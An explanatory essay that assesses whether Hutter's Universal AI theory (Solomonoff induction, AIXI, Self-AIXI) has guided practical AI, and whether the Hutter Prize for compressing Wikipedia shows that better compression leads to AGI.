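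The bound on the squared errors of Solomonoff's predictor follows from a guarantee about this same loss. For any computable source, the predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the source gives it, and each bit of the source's complexity halves that fraction. If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the predictor's total loss is therefore at most about 1,000 bits more than the loss of someone who knew the source from the start, however long the sequence is.

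This argument does not show that a language model is a universal predictor. People wrote most of its training data, so perfect training would lead to a mixture weighted by what people write. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) instead used data from random programs. They generated the programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output, which was at most 256 symbols long. They tested five types of network in three sizes, and also trained them on two easier kinds of data: sequences from random context trees, and a set of 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

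The context trees gave the clearest result, because the best possible predictor for them is known to be context tree weighting, the algorithm inside MC-AIXI. The largest transformer matched it, which suggests that the network had learned to weigh the possible trees as a Bayesian would. No computable ideal exists for the output of random programs, but larger networks predicted it better, and all of them beat a loose upper limit on Solomonoff's loss. Transformers trained on this output also became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, which were not in their training data.

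But the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. A true universal predictor would improve as a sequence went on. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee their networks are universal, and suggest only that one could see the abilities of language models as a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

Li and Teng analyzed a rough approximation whose average loss is slightly above the minimum. Its predictions are only slightly worse than the best possible when averaged over all environments in proportion to their prior weight, but they can be terrible in a single rare environment. For example, a predictor might guess at random for a million steps after an opening sequence that has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in training. This raises the average loss by at most a thousandth of a bit, so training would do almost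 nothing to correct it. Yet in an environment that always begins with that sequence, the predictor does no better than chance for a million steps. In general, the possible damage doubles with each extra bit of the environment's complexity.

This is a serious weakness in the reply, because much of Solomonoff induction's appeal is that it works in every computable environment, while an approximation is guaranteed to work well only on average. The result may help to explain why language models do well on benchmarks but still fail on unusual problems. It also suggests that developers should increase the share of training data for rare tasks that matter. A thousandfold increase for one kind of task cuts its worst-case penalty a thousandfold, provided the overall gap stays the same. However, developers have to know in advance which rare tasks matter.

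### Turning planning into prediction

Unlike a language model, which only predicts, AIXI also chooses actions, through a search too large to carry out. The reply's last step is to show that a good enough predictor can replace most of that search.

Catt and colleagues defined an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would collect if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. That choice becomes new evidence about its own behaviour, so its next estimates assume a slightly better agent. Self-AIXI takes a maximum only at the present step, whereas the formula for AIXI also takes one at every future step.

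A simple case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent can either take 0.6 points or enter a room with two buttons, and it knows that one button is worth 1 point and the other nothing. AIXI plans ahead and enters the room for the full point. Self-AIXI might begin by expecting to press either button with equal probability, so it values the room at only 0.5 points and takes the 0.6. It would press the right button if it entered, but if it never enters, it may never learn this about itself.

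Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but they had to assume that cases of roughly this kind don't occur. They conjectured that the assumption would hold except in exotic examples. Meulemans and colleagues later proved that for some choices of environment and universal machine, Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI. Kim and Lee addressed the problem by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. The agent then occasionally enters the room, discovers which button it presses, and starts to go in on purpose. However, its performance only comes close to the best achievable.

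Kim and Lee's own agent goes further and predicts the long-run reward of each action without a model of the environment. They compared a computable version with MC-AIXI on Kuhn poker, rock-paper-scissors and the 4×4 grid. The new agent earned more reward in limited computing time because it didn't have to run a search, although MC-AIXI can still reach the best possible score with far more computation. Catt and colleagues' approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two. These results are encouraging for the theory, but in 2009 MC-AIXI had already mastered the games that Kim and Lee used.

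### Guidance, or explanation after the fact?

The order of events suggests that the theory has explained working methods rather than produced them. Speech researchers used log loss to score language models in the 1970s, and large language models were in wide use before Grau-Moya and colleagues trained models on random programs. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model and then trains a network to predict the moves its planning selects, came before Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues describe the reasoning behind MuZero's technique as purely heuristic and offer their theorem as a justification for it. Methods that learn the value of actions without a model of the environment go back at least to 1989, and they had long dominated practical reinforcement learning when Kim and Lee proved that such an agent could be near-optimal in general environments.

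The theory has guided a few working systems, though on a much smaller scale than the systems that now lead the field. MC-AIXI came directly from the theory. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) credits the Hutter Prize, Hutter's contest for compressing Wikipedia text, as its original inspiration. It uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor, and aims to solve a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed.

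The theory has also produced advice that builders could still use. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest mixing the output of random programs into ordinary training data. They proved that one can favour the more interesting programs without losing universality, and in their tiny language this raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. The proof works because favouring some programs amounts to choosing a different universal machine, and the same freedom of choice allows the bad priors that trap AIXI. However, the theory does not identify which programs are interesting to people. Human text already reflects much of what interests people, which is one reason language models got so far without Solomonoff's theory.

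### What Hutter's own colleagues now say

Hutter, Legg and others published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and have since revised it to include results from that autumn. It describes the path from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and treats AIXI as the far end of that path.

Genewein and colleagues argue that training a huge model on internet text can count as a limited form of universal prediction, that much of AIXI's planning can move into the predictor, and that AIXI's example suggests adding explicit planning on top. They see this as some reason to think that present methods could reach ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. For instance, it is not known whether models fine-tuned with rewards learn to plan in anything like AIXI's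 way. They also concede that a specialised method such as a large transformer may beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tasks broaden towards everything computable.

The paper acknowledges that modern AI is arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", and that nobody has yet derived practical algorithms from AIXI that scale. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

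The history of thermodynamics supports Hutter more than that remark suggests. Steam engines were at work for a century before Sadi Carnot explained in 1824 what limits their efficiency, and his theory then helped engineers to improve them. But engineers can calculate Carnot's limit for a particular engine, while nobody can calculate AIXI's score or how far a given system falls short of it. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives it off at 300, for example, can turn at most 62.5% of that heat into work, so its designer knows how much it could still be improved.

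Genewein, Hutter and their colleagues also accept that people may build ASI, and so go well past AGI, before anyone has unified Hutter's theory with the practice of deep learning.

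## Does the Hutter Prize show that better compression leads to AGI?

Hutter has also tried to guide AI builders by funding the Hutter Prize, which since 2006 has offered money to programmers who can compress a sample of Wikipedia further than anyone has before. The compression must be lossless, meaning that a program can restore the original file exactly. Hutter reasons that a program can compress text better only by predicting it better, and that an agent needs good predictions to act well. The link between compression and prediction has been proven. There is also good evidence that language models become more capable as they get better at predicting text, but almost none of it comes from the prize.

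### Why compression is prediction

A predictor gives a probability to each possible next symbol. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, uses those probabilities to produce a compressed file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual first symbol's part, divides that among the possible second symbols, and so on.

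Suppose the predictor gave the first symbol a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/4, and the interval left after both runs from 3/8 to 1/2. Every number in that interval begins 0.011 in binary, so the three bits 011 are enough to identify it. The decompressor runs the same predictor, divides the interval in the same way, and recovers the two symbols.

The first symbol took one bit and the second took two. In general, a symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so doubling p saves one bit. The average number of bits per symbol is the log loss that developers minimise when they train a language model, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. A compressor can therefore use any language model, and a better predictor makes a smaller file.

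In the contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter gives the example of a 1,000-digit string that begins 14159. Someone who sees no pattern in it needs about 3.3 bits per digit, or 3,300 bits in all, to encode it. Someone who recognises the digits of π can replace them with a short program and predict the next digit.

Hutter chose text because predicting it well seems to require understanding. The prize's FAQ includes a passage from a Wikipedia article on markup languages with twelve words blanked out. Simple pattern matching recovers a few. But one blank is the number of types of reference, and a reader has to count the types listed after it to fill it in.

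### How the contest works

On the prize's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Hutter says he wants "to encourage development of intelligent compressors/programs as a path to AGI". The contest began with a fund of €50,000 and a file called enwik8, which holds 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. In 2020 Hutter raised the fund to €500,000 and upgraded the file to enwik9, which holds one billion bytes and is the one contestants now compress. About three quarters of enwik9 is ordinary text, and the rest is tables, links and other markup.

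The Hutter Prize rules allow a program 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip developers use to train neural networks. The time limit depends on the speed of the machine and is about 50 hours on the organisers' computers. Hutter wants to reward better algorithms rather than bigger budgets, and to keep the contest open to people with ordinary computers.

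The size of the decompressor counts towards the score. Otherwise, someone could submit an empty archive with a 1 GB decompressor that contained all of enwik9. The size of the compressor counts too, which discourages contestants from filling it with hand-prepared tables of words.

If L is the previous record and S is the new total size, the winner receives

$$\text{award} = 500{,}000\text{ euros}\times\frac{L-S}{L}.$$

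In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the record from 112,578,322 bytes to 110,793,128 with a program called fx2-cmix. This 1.59% reduction is worth about €7,930 in prize money, but the prize page lists €7,950 because Hutter rounded the percentage first. The new record is about 0.89 bits per character, counting each byte as a character.

At the end of April 2026, the Hutter Prize page still listed fx2-cmix as the record. It showed eight awards since 2006, totaling €37,895. Two later entries, cmix-lex by Ibrahim Marcouch and cmix-obias, build on fx2-cmix. Cmix-obias adds a small neural network trained in advance.

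### Do the winners understand Wikipedia?

Hutter argues in the FAQ that if a program compresses enwik9 better than a person could, it should be smarter than a person, and that most people would call it AGI. To estimate what a person could do, he uses experiments in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text. The results suggest that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a human reader. At 0.6 bits, enwik9 would shrink to 75 MB. Hutter expects the record to improve by at most 1% a year, and at that rate it would take almost forty years to reach 75 MB.

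But the record is already well inside Shannon's range. The upper end, 1.3 bits, corresponds to about 162 MB, and ordinary compressors passed that long ago. Matt Mahoney, whose program set the first baseline for the prize, runs a separate ranking, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, with no prize money and looser hardware limits. In March 2026, 30 programs on it had compressed the file to less than 162 MB, one of them in about a minute. None of these programs is close to human intelligence. The comparison is loose, partly because markup is easier to predict than the prose Shannon used, so nobody knows what score on enwik9 would match a person's.

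The way the record program works is also discouraging, because Hutter had predicted in the FAQ that the major progress would come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, rather than from rules that people write. The program combines the predictions of 461 models and adjusts their weights as it processes the text, so it does learn from the data. But much of its improvement on the previous winner came from features that Orav and Knoll designed by hand. According to their notes on *fx2-cmix*, they programmed it to recognise types of words, such as articles and conjunctions, and to ignore some of them when predicting what comes next. They also rearranged the encyclopedia so that similar articles follow one another. They used a large neural network outside the contest to find a good order, and then moved some kinds of page by hand.

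The scoring partly explains this. In the lecture *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) argues that the code needed for deep understanding adds more bits than the understanding saves. If a program understands an article well enough to double the probability it gives to one word, it saves one bit. The smallest award now requires a saving of nearly nine million bits. Exploiting regularities in Wikipedia's formatting saves bits with less code, and the rules allow a program that fails on every file except enwik9. Fraser concludes that nobody knows whether the winning programs have learned grammar, meaning or just formatting.

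### The evidence from language models

Better evidence for Hutter's idea comes from outside the contest. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter, used the predictions of a language model called Chinchilla to run an arithmetic coder. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. DeepMind had trained it mainly on text, but it compressed patches of images to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. The figures were 58.5% for PNG, which is designed for images, and 30.3% for FLAC, which is designed for sound. This suggests that some of what Chinchilla had learned about finding patterns in text carried over to other data.

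These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, while each test dataset was 1 GB. With the model included, the compressed data was about 140 times its original size, or 14,000%. Chinchilla would have to compress about 1,000 GB of speech before its total, including the model, was smaller than FLAC's.

Smaller models do better on this measure but still compress less well than the prize-winning programs. Tsai (2026) used a language model, without training it further, to compress enwik9 to about 18% of its size, counting the model itself. Orav and Knoll's program reached 11.1%.

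In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested Hutter's idea more directly. They compared how well about thirty public language models compressed recent text with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

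That strongly supports using compression to compare language models, but it supports the prize less strongly because Huang and colleagues did not count the size of the models. The models were also built in much the same way, and more training data and computing power tend to improve both compression and benchmark scores. The correlation does not show that improving compression by other means, such as rearranging Wikipedia's articles, will also make a program more capable.

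The Hutter Prize also tests only half of Hutter's own proposal for general AI, because compressing a fixed file doesn't show how well a program chooses actions.

### Is the contest too small?

Gwern Branwen, in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, argues that the rule that makes the contest fair, which counts a model's size as part of the compressed result, has also made the contest irrelevant. AI now improves through huge models trained on huge amounts of text, and the rule excludes such models. If a model is 1 terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits on each byte of text, it would have to compress about 800 terabytes before the saving made up for its extra size.

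The limit is much tighter on enwik9. The present record is 111 MB, and even a perfect predictor could save no more than that. A winning entry therefore has room for at most about 55 million two-byte parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in Chinchilla.

Branwen also finds that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and suggests that its most lasting contribution may be two convenient test files. Exceptions include the visual puzzle solver described earlier, whose design the prize inspired. James Bowery, who helps to organise the contest, defends its record in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* (2024), pointing out that the winners have been predicting the next token since 2006, long before this became fashionable. But speech researchers were doing it decades earlier, and the winners' early start doesn't show that they influenced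 the people who built language models.

Hutter's answer to the problem of size, given in the Hutter Prize FAQ, is that a neural network's trained parameters don't have to be stored. He notes that an untrained network takes very little code to describe. The compressor can start with one and train it on each piece of text after encoding it. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and trains it on each piece after recovering it, so both have the same parameters at the same point in the text. Hutter says the solution is to use a larger file if 1 GB is too little text to learn from.

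Hutter also suspects that huge models may look better than they are, because their training data may have included the test text. This worry is reasonable for Wikipedia, but memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli (2026) used a small language model to compress a document published after the model's training ended, and needed only 0.723 bits per byte.

*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) shows how far Hutter's answer works. It describes a compressor whose only predictor is a transformer with 163 million parameters, which keeps learning as it reads enwik9. The compressor starts from a smaller, pretrained network that takes up 4.33 MB. The decompressor repeats the learning, so the full set of parameters never has to be stored. The compressed file, decompressor and starting network total 105,388,353 bytes.

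He entered tufazip in Mahoney's benchmark in September 2026, and it ranked second at the time. It could not win the Hutter Prize because it needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file, as Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*.

Under Mahoney's scoring, which leaves out the compressor, fx2-cmix comes to 110,351,665 bytes, so tufazip's total is 4.5% smaller. The prize's winners took from 2019 to 2024 to reduce the record by 5%. This comparison supports Branwen's view that the limit on computing power holds back neural networks in the contest. Hutter's method removes the need to store a large network, but training one still takes far more computation than the rules allow.

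However, tufazip also shows that a better score may be little evidence of progress toward AGI. It comfortably beats the prize's record, but it is a small network trained mostly on one gigabyte of text, and it is clearly not AGI. Neural networks alone are also not the best compressors. By late November 2026, according to Downing, a dozen programs that combine a neural network with other methods could beat tufazip's score.

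Hutter keeps GPUs out because he thinks they stifle new ideas by favouring algorithms that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. His limits let unusual algorithms compete, and he hopes that a winner would excel at some AI task, or even solve AGI, if it had a thousand times the resources. That could happen, but a method that wins on one processor may not do much better when run on a thousand. Orav and Knoll's program gets its results from hundreds of carefully tuned models and detailed knowledge of how Wikipedia is written, and neither offers an obvious way to use much more computing power.

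Branwen proposes a different contest, in which programs would predict future changes to Wikipedia. Nobody could cheat by storing the answers, because they would not exist yet, so the contest would not need to penalize models for their size. Every program would have the same amount of computing power and would see the current champion's predictions. It would score only for the bits it saved beyond those predictions, so a larger model that only reproduced them would score nothing. This would test prediction at the scale where AI now improves, but it would drop the Hutter Prize's demand for the shortest complete description of the data, the part of the prize that comes most directly from Hutter's theory.
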